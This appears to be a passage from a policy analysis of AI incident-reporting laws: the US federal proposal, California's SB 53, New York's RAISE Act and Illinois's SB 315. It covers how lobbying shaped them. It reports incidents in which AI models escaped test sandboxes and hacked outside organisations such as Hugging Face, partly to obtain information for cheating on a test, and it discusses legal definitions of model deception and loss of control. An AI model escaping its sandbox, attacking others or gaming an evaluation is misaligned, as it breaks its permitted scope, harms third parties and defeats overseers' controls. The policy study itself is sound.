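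The security complaints were stronger. SIIA pointed out that if a company emailed an encrypted file and then its password, an intruder in the recipient's inbox could get both. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted the reports, also recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. All three business associations warned that people could obtain reports through freedom-of-information requests. Better security would have made reporting less risky for the companies without reducing what BIS learned.

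None of the three asked for a waiver for a named company, and the proposed section contained no procedure for granting one. The only relief a single company could request under the section was extra time to answer follow-up questions. Companies could comment individually and mark parts of their submissions as confidential, so the public record may not include every request.

### The fear of later rules

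The law firm Dorsey (2024) observed that the proposal did not itself restrict AI development, but that the information collected could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI activities. Companies had good reason to expect this, because BIS wrote that the reports would help the government decide whether it needed to act to make models safer, protect them from theft or counter dangerous capabilities. A developer whose red-team tests had found something alarming would have had more reason to worry about the rules that might follow than about the 333 hours.

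The fear of new controls proved reasonable, but BIS issued them without the reports. On 13 January 2025, before any company had filed a quarterly report, BIS published new export controls on AI technology, which DLA Piper (2025) described in a client note. BIS had information from an earlier survey, but nothing public shows whether it used the answers in writing the controls. A developer that avoided the reporting duty would still have faced the controls, so avoiding it may have helped the developer less than it expected.

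### How the proposal ended

BIS collected some reports before the revocation. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this a pilot. The proposal refers to companies that had completed the survey but does not say how many there were. The survey probably asked about three topics that SIIA raised in its comment. SIIA objected to a focus on whether companies would "pause" development or deployment, asked for room to explain the role of outside evaluators, and discussed the benchmarks that BIS was collecting.

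Ansari argues that the order proved that compute-based reporting is administratively workable, even though nobody has tested the accuracy of such reports against companies trying to evade them. The survey supports only part of this claim. It shows that BIS could find developers and get answers from some of them, but the quarterly system never operated, and outsiders cannot see how complete the answers were.

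By 24 January 2025, according to DLA Piper, Trump had repealed the order and signalled a review of all Biden-era AI guidance. The proposal had passed the comment stage but was not yet final. The law firm Freshfields had expected a final notice to follow the comment period, and the government's regulatory agenda listed the rule in the "Final Rule Stage" in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

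That label is weak evidence that a final rule was imminent. Several proposals on the same list were still at that stage the following September, including one on electronic filing of reports under a nuclear inspection agreement. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2025 fiscal year did not include AI reporting among BIS's four most important upcoming rules.

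The reporting rule also remained in the "Final Rule Stage" in the spring 2025 agenda, months after Trump had revoked the order behind it (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025). The agenda included an entry for rescinding the January export controls but none for withdrawing the reporting proposal. The notice on BIS's website (BIS, 2024) carries only the original summary. Officials most likely left a dormant entry in place. The proposal cites the revoked order as part of its legal authority and takes most of its questions from that order, so BIS would have had to rewrite the proposal before issuing a final rule.

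The revocation released every developer at once, so none needed its own exemption. The revocation is poor evidence that lobbying defeats reporting duties. CCIA and SIIA had expressed support for the order's aims, and all three business associations had asked for a lighter version of the rule. None of the three asked in their comments for the order to be revoked, though companies may have pressed for that in private.

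The case is better evidence of how easily a reporting duty can disappear when it rests on a president's order. BIS had to publish a proposal and consider public comments, and it had not finished the rule almost 15 months after Biden signed the order. Trump needed only a signature to revoke it. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have made them harder for a new president to cancel. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or BIS's older power to send companies mandatory surveys. Federal officials returned to AI reporting in 2026, through new executive orders and bills in Congress.

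## California's incident reports for frontier developers

California's duty to report AI incidents comes from a statute, SB 53, so a governor cannot cancel it alone, the way Trump cancelled the executive order behind the federal proposal. A developer that wants relief has to persuade legislators or the officials who run the reporting system. The legislature publishes successive versions of its bills, with committee analyses, so outsiders can compare what companies asked for with what changed.

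### What a developer must report

SB 53 requires every company above the 10^26 FLOP threshold to report critical safety incidents. The $500 million revenue threshold, which brings the stricter duties of a "large" developer, counts affiliates' revenue too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists four kinds:

- Weight theft: someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and a death or injury results.
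- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes a death or injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. Falls in share prices do not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that was already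 publicly available in similar form.

When an incident poses an imminent danger, SB 53 requires the developer to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering it. The developer must also report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Because both deadlines depend on discovery, a developer that makes little effort to find incidents can delay them. Large developers must publish a description of how they identify incidents, but the law sets no standard for how well they do it.

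The developer can amend its short report later. Unlike a developer following the EU's Code of Practice, it does not have to analyse the incident's root causes or list corrective measures.

Large developers must submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries can cover unreleased models, and the office must restrict access to staff who need to know. The summaries could alert officials to a danger before it causes a reportable incident, but they contain only the company's own conclusions.

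A developer may redact its published safety frameworks and transparency reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Officials may share the confidential incident reports within government, though CalMatters (2025) noted that even the governor and legislators may receive versions without material that companies call trade secrets.

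The office's anonymised yearly summaries begin on 1 January 2027. SB 53 does not require the office to release a count before then, so the public may not know how many reports the office received in the first year.

SB 53's deemed-compliance clause allows the office to designate a federal standard only if it is at least as strict as California's. According to *California enacts major AI safety legislation for frontier AI developers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer that notifies the office and follows the federal standard counts as compliant until the developer withdraws or the office decides that the standard no longer qualifies.

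### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 replaced a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, all overseen by a new state board. A developer whose model caused harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. Developers would have had 72 hours to report incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

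Several of the largest developers opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), set out the company's opposition and its support for federal regulation. Eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened, according to Pho. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

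That objection does not explain why SB 53, the bill that followed, kept the compute threshold but dropped most of the obligations. The working group of researchers that the governor set up after the veto explains this better. Its June 2025 report emphasised transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener built SB 53 on it. CalMatters describes the result as a compromise that replaced regulatory control with transparency.

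SB 53 then became narrower in its last two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed the 8 July text for an earlier hearing, so that version can be compared directly with the later one.

| Part of the duty | Text of 8 July 2025 | Text of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Any unauthorised access, change or copying | Only if it causes death or injury |
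| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property | Death or injury |
| Deception | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Scale of catastrophic risk | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from a single incident |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
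| Internal-use risk assessments | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |

At the July hearing, the committee had proposed its own amendments. Most made the bill stricter, for example by requiring yearly independent audits from 2030 and setting the 24-hour deadline for imminent threats. One added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare start-ups.

The committee's September analysis lists 13 changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The legislature dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. It also took internal-use assessments out of public view and limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm.

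Dropping the audits saved developers paperwork. Removing incidents from the list saved them very little work, since a report can fit on a page, but it spared them from telling the state about embarrassing events. The smaller fine probably mattered least, because neither the old fine nor the new one does much to persuade a company that expects to keep an incident secret. The developer in the earlier example would lose $200 million whether it reported an incident or someone else discovered it. Under a $10 million fine, it would report if it put the chance of discovery above about 95 percent. Under a $1 million fine, that threshold rises to about 99.5 percent.

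The narrower definitions also have a practical defence, which is that injuries and deaths are easier to recognise and a list limited to them produces fewer trivial reports. Under the July text, any unauthorised access to a model's weights was reportable, even if an employee opened the wrong folder and no harm followed. The legislature could have dealt with trivial cases more precisely, for example by excluding accidental access by staff. Requiring death or injury excludes nearly every theft of weights, because a thief who copies a model may not hurt anyone until long afterwards, if ever.

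### Which changes companies asked for

The committee ties the narrowing to opponents as a group and does not link any change to a particular organisation. In September, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only late the week before. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reported that the law became weaker after industry lobbying.

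Two of the changes in the table are not on the committee's list. One moved incident reports from the attorney general to the emergency office. This might have suited developers, since the attorney general is the official who can sue them, but the analysis does not attribute the move to developers. The other made the law stricter by halving the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe.

Anthropic, which develops frontier models and would have to report under the law, supported SB 53 alongside labour and civil society groups, so developers did not lobby as a bloc. Its support alone does not show whether it thought the rules were right, easy to meet with its existing practices, or more burdensome for its rivals.

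OpenAI's position is less clear. On 11 August 2025, between the two versions of the bill, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with its requirements once the developer had either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency.

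The request covered every frontier developer, but OpenAI was well placed to benefit. The week before, it had announced that it would sign the EU code and said it was the first US AI company to do so. It had also committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models for capabilities relevant to national security. If California had granted the request in full, OpenAI could have met the state's requirements through commitments it had already made or announced.

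The letter argued that federal experts, unlike states, can run tests that need classified information, and that conflicting state rules would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. In a post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that states were considering about 1,000 AI bills and that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The point about classified testing is sound, but testing a model for dangerous abilities does not tell California whether the model has since caused an incident. Signatories of the EU code report incidents to Brussels, so California might not have learned of them without a separate agreement to share those reports.

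The law's federal clause resembles the request but is much narrower:

| | OpenAI's request | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What can substitute | The EU code, a similar framework or a federal safety agreement | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates |
| Duties it can replace | The state's requirements for frontier developers | Incident reporting |
| Test of equivalence | None beyond being "parallel" or safety-oriented | At least as strict as SB 53 |
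| Who can end it | Not specified | The developer or the Office of Emergency Services |

Any link between OpenAI's letter and the clause is an inference. The timing fits, because the clause appears in the committee's September summary of the incident-reporting provisions but not in its July summary. However, the committee does not list the clause among its concessions to opponents, and the letter never mentions SB 53. Any link between OpenAI and the higher revenue threshold is also an inference. OpenAI had asked the state to exempt smaller developers, but the committee had proposed a revenue threshold a month earlier, and smaller developers that exceed the compute threshold still have to report incidents.

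News reports disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against it in 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls the company's later support a change of emphasis, because the 2025 letter did not mention the bill. OpenAI's formal opposition to SB 1047 is well documented. The 2025 letter, however, asked for relief from state rules in general, and the committee did not name OpenAI among SB 53's opponents.

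### The Hugging Face breach and the four kinds of incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a prototype it did not plan to release. The test environment should have been cut off from the internet. The models escaped it, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained information that would have let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, according to Diario TI.

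California officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. The law's wording supports them more clearly for some kinds of incident than for others.

The weight theft category does not fit, because public accounts describe a break-in at another company, not the theft of a frontier model's weights. No one died or was injured either. The models' conduct fits the catastrophic harm category well, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

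Most people would call the episode a loss of control, and the governor's office later used the phrase. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so models can break into any number of companies without triggering a report as long as the damage is to data and money and stays below $1 billion.

Deception is the hardest category to judge. SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exemption probably did not apply. The law covers deception used to get around a developer's controls or monitoring, and the models escaped by exploiting a software flaw. A lawyer could still argue that models trying to cheat on a test are deceiving the people who set it. The state would also have had to show that the models' behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. It might have had an argument based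 on what a similar escape by a more capable model could do, but a developer could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report the incident.

The incident would probably have been reportable under the text of 8 July 2025. Loss of control then included damage to money or property, and Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating and repairing the intrusion. OpenAI could have disputed whether those costs counted, but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the incident to the state. The committee attributed the later requirement of death or injury, among other changes, to opponents' concerns. This is the best-documented link in California between industry pressure and information that the state did not receive. The documents do not show that OpenAI asked for that change, or that anyone had an incident like this in mind.

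The public learned about the breach anyway. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget reported. In September OpenAI published six more reports of worrying behaviour by its agents, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Voluntary disclosure therefore revealed more than SB 53, read strictly, would have required. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses which incidents to describe and when.

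### OpenAI's request and the governor's order

A month after the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that evade a developer's internal controls. The wording Engadget quotes would require developers to look for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which would help them discover such incidents sooner, but it does not mention a duty to tell the state what they find.

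Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the proposal could also protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that large companies could absorb such costs more easily than newer ones, and that the rules could form a "moat" around established developers. He added that the protections might still be necessary. In 2025, OpenAI argued for exempting small companies on the same grounds. A monitoring duty that applied only above the $500 million threshold would limit the problem, though developers just above it would still pay a larger share of their revenue than OpenAI.

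Newsom responded with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. It listed four to consider:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out audits
- having such organisations check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file
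- requiring a working "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported

The order could not change the definition, because only the legislature can amend the statute. It also stated that some AI agents had been hacking other companies undetected for months. However broadly the law defines an incident, a report due 15 days after discovery is of little use in such a case.

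### Proposals to amend the law

SB 53's incident reporting has three weaknesses that amendments could correct. The harm thresholds are high, the reports contain little, and few people can see them. The Hugging Face breach shows the problem with the high thresholds. Even if the breach had met them, a short statement would not have explained how the models escaped or whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw. Limited sharing most affects other developers and companies like Hugging Face, which need to know how an attack worked to prevent the next one.

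The state's recommendations address the thresholds most directly. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, calls for wider incident reporting. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, shorter than the 72 hours in the bill Newsom vetoed. Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University.

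A 48-hour deadline would add little paperwork if the report stayed short, because developers can already correct a report after filing it. A wider definition could add much more, because developers run very large numbers of tests. If every minor escape from a test environment counted, the office could receive many trivial reports, as in Takáts's model of banks. A definition limited to models that reach systems outside the developer would cover the Hugging Face breach and limit the number of reports, but it would miss a model that disables its developer's monitoring while staying within the developer's systems. SB 53 already covers some of those cases as deception.

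Several recommendations would restore provisions that the legislature removed in 2025. Independent verification would return in a stronger form than the yearly audits, covering training, development and deployment. Whistleblower protection would again include contractors and would extend to former employees. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the verification organisations would give state regulators unredacted findings. The state would then depend less on what developers chose to report.

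Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. The recommendations therefore suggest that the state could assign auditors to evaluations, and could license auditors and revoke the licences of those that are not independent enough.

Other recommendations would make it riskier for developers to report incidents. Officials could order an emergency shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. They could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Developers could challenge a shutdown order in court, but the order would take effect immediately. A company deciding whether an ambiguous event counts as an incident would have to consider that reporting it might help officials justify shutting down its most valuable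 product. The shutdown power may still be worth having, but it makes independent verification more important, because developers would have a stronger reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly or to lobby for a narrower one.

The recommendations need the legislature's approval to become law, and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Companies that won a narrower definition in 2025 can lobby on the same provisions again, this time after a breach that the definition did not cover. Until the legislature acts, a developer whose models repeat the Hugging Face attack has no clear duty to report it to California.

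## New York and Illinois: copying and changing the California law

From 1 January 2027, frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents to New York and Illinois as well as California. Both states copied California's definition of an incident, so a developer whose models repeated the Hugging Face attack would have no clear duty to tell them either. New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025 but gave it up in a deal with the governor, Kathy Hochul.

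### The bill New York passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The text the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. They had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Unlike SB 53, the bill also barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

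A developer had 72 hours to report critical harm. It also had to report four other kinds of event, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" that the risk of critical harm had increased:

- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested
- theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
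- unauthorised use of a model

An event could have been reportable even if nobody was hurt. The evidence requirement would have excluded trivial events, although the developer would have been the first to judge whether an event met it.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified under the June text. The models escaped a test environment, which is a failure of controls, and then attacked another company without being asked. OpenAI could have argued that this did not increase the risk of critical harm, or that its unreleased prototype was exempt because the law covered only models developed, deployed or operating in New York. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, which would have been in March 2026, four months before the breach.

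### What the governor's amendment changed

Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026.

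| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Training run above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Training run above 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million | Mixed |
| Other developers above 10^26 FLOP | No duties | Report incidents and publish basic facts about each model | Tightened |
| Reportable events without injury | Four kinds, if they show increased risk | Deception that increases catastrophic risk, or damage above $1 billion | Loosened |
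| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Kept, with an addition |
| Unreasonably risky models | Deployment banned | No ban | Loosened |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million | Loosened |
| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs | Tightened |
| Power to add reporting rules | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Tightened |
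| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 | Loosened |

The amendment reduced the duties of some companies and extended the law to others. A start-up that spent $300 million on a training run but earned $50 million a year would have had every duty under the June text. Under the amended law, it must only report incidents and publish a short description of each model, and it does not face fines. The June text would not have covered a company that completed a 10^26 FLOP run for $60 million, but that company must now report incidents. The amended law also no longer covers smaller models trained on the output of a large model, a method called distillation.

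The lower fines weaken an already weak incentive to report. The developer in the earlier example would lose $200 million, before any fine, whether it reported or was found out. With a $30 million fine for a repeat violation, it gains from reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 87 percent. Cutting that fine to $3 million raises the threshold to 98.5 percent.

The amendment also changed who receives the reports. Under the June text, they went to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and the bill did not exempt them from public-records requests. They now go to the new office and are exempt from those requests. The office must consider forwarding them to the attorney general but is not required to forward them. As in California, the official who can sue developers will not receive their reports automatically.

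The state gained some things in return. The amended law creates an office to do the work that the June text gave to officials with other jobs, and it charges large developers for the running costs. Like California, New York will receive summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but developers need the office's agreement to report on any schedule other than a quarterly one.

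### What the industry asked for

Two trade associations asked Hochul to veto the June bill. One was NetChoice, which represents online businesses. In its letter of 17 June 2025, *NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, Hedger (2025) argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, blame developers for other people's misuse, rely on vague standards such as "unreasonable risk", slow innovation, and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. Hedger did not mention incident reports or the 72-hour deadline.

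CCIA, which had also opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it, called for a veto the same day. CCIA (2025) objected that developers would be liable for uses of their models that they could not control. In October, after Newsom signed SB 53, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) set out how the New York bill differed from it. Four of the differences concerned developers' duties, and the amendment dealt with most of them:

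- **Safeguards.** CCIA complained that the bill required "appropriate" safeguards without defining them. The amendment removed the requirement.
- **Fines.** The amendment cut them to California's level for a first violation.
- **Casualty threshold.** CCIA called New York's figure of 100 people more stringent than California's 50, although a higher threshold covers fewer events. The amendment adopted California's figure, which made the law slightly stricter.
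- **Deadline.** CCIA contrasted New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. The amendment kept 72 hours.

The industry did not get its veto, but it got most of the California law in place of the bill it opposed. Hochul's complaint about specificity resembles NetChoice's complaint about vagueness, and her case for "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, addresses the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. These similarities may reflect industry influence, but a governor could reach both views by comparing the two laws, and the associations asked for a veto in their letters, not for alignment with California.

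The changes that individual developers asked for are harder to establish. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office complained of "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", but a spending total does not show which company wanted which change. On the other side, the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project (2025) publicised a letter from more than 150 parents urging Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it.

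### The campaign against the bill's sponsor

In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding, an industry-funded super PAC called Leading the Future said it would spend millions to keep Bores out of Congress. Bores writes in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that the group raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

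The group opposed the June bill but accepted the amended one, according to the Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). It says it supports AI regulation led by Congress. It still attacked Bores. Think Big, which gets most of its money from Leading the Future, spent more than $8 million against him, according to federal records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Groups that favour stricter rules spent $19 million supporting him. One of them, Public First Action, had received about half of its money from Anthropic.

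Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. It is hard to credit the industry's money with his defeat, because Lasher was expected to win and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The result also didn't help the industry much on policy, since Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda on AI.

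The law was settled three months before the vote, so most of the spending could not have changed it. The spending was more likely meant to deter other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to politicians, and Bores writes that the group's founders wanted to "make an example" of the campaign. For the large developer in the earlier example, which had $205 million at stake, an $8 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of relief elsewhere by four percentage points.

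The campaign against Bores did not deter legislators in Illinois, an early test of its effect. While the campaign was under way, the state Senate passed a frontier AI bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, and defines an incident the same way. But Illinois developers report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

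The main addition is an annual audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act is unclear about whether officials can demand the full report. One clause gives them access subject to the developer's redactions, while another keeps any unredacted copy they hold out of public records.

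The audit covers the developer's safety framework, its published reports on models and its internal-use summaries. It does not cover incident reports, so an auditor has no duty to check whether a developer reported everything it should have. An auditor might still find some reporting failures, because the framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework.

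OpenAI endorsed the bill as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The endorsement fits the earlier argument that the largest developers care more about disclosure than paperwork, because the bill added audits but did not widen the list of incidents they must disclose. It would also make sense if OpenAI sincerely believes that audits make AI safer.

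Large developers must also file a disclosure statement in both states and renew it annually in Illinois and every two years in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and each state publishes a list of filers. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size, but the agencies can impose it after a hearing, without going to court.

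Both states divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers. Suppose administration costs $5 million a year and ten developers pay equal shares of $500,000. If one of them won an exemption, the other nine would each pay about $556,000. The increase is too small to set off heavy lobbying, but it gives competitors a reason to notice when a rival gets special treatment. Neither law specifies how to calculate the shares, so large developers may argue over whether to base them on revenue.

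New York and Illinois, like California, let a federal standard replace state requirements. In New York, the standard can replace only incident reporting, and developers must still send the state copies of their federal reports. In Illinois, it can replace the whole act if it requires equivalent audits, and developers do not have to send the state copies. Illinois could therefore receive no incident reports, even if its developers are well audited.

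A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), proposed much more generous relief. Unlike SB 315, it would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also meet that condition by agreeing to EU safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency, which is close to what OpenAI asked California for in 2025.

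### One definition in three states

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard. DLA Piper (2026) sees an "emerging de facto national standard", while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right, because the definitions match but the deadlines, audits and fees differ.

Matching definitions save work. A developer with a reportable incident must notify four offices, but its lawyers have to decide only once whether the event qualifies, and it can send nearly the same short statement to all four. California's longer deadline saves little effort because New York and Illinois require the statement within 72 hours.

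The drawback of aligning the definitions is that one decision not to report now leaves all three states uninformed. If New York had kept its June definition, a breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably have led to a report to at least one state, and other states could have asked about it. The change removed that safeguard along with the duplicate paperwork, and it most benefited the firms with the most to disclose.

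Uniformity could also make the gap harder to close. If California widens its definition in 2027, as Newsom's recommendations propose, New York and Illinois will keep the old one until they amend their own laws. Developers could then oppose California's change on the grounds that it would make state rules inconsistent. New York's office could respond without a new statute, because it can consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what a developer did after an incident. It is uncertain whether that power covers events outside the statutory definition, and a developer could challenge such a rule in court. The office has not yet started receiving reports, and companies that prefer the narrow definition can now lobby the officials who will write its rules.

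## US federal reporting in 2026: executive orders, the White House task force and bills in Congress

While three states were writing reporting duties into law, the federal government had none. Trump had revoked Biden's order, ending the plan for quarterly reports, and nothing replaced it for more than a year. Federal interest returned in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual skill at hacking. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new models, and in October a White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately. Neither created a legal duty to report, but several bills in Congress would, and some would also override the state laws.

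### The order Trump postponed

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it when executives were already travelling to the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the draft would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated the wording for weeks and briefed the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated their support.

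David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, reportedly phoned the president that day to object. Kahn reports similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models. According to Semafor, some officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office sympathized with the objectors. Musk has denied the reports about him. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a record of the calls. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

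Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Politico, cited by Kahn, reported that Sacks later told Trump the reviews would become a licensing system in practice and slow the release of new models. Sacks also feared that a future administration could easily make them mandatory. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who would do the testing, so lobbying may not have been the only cause of the delay.

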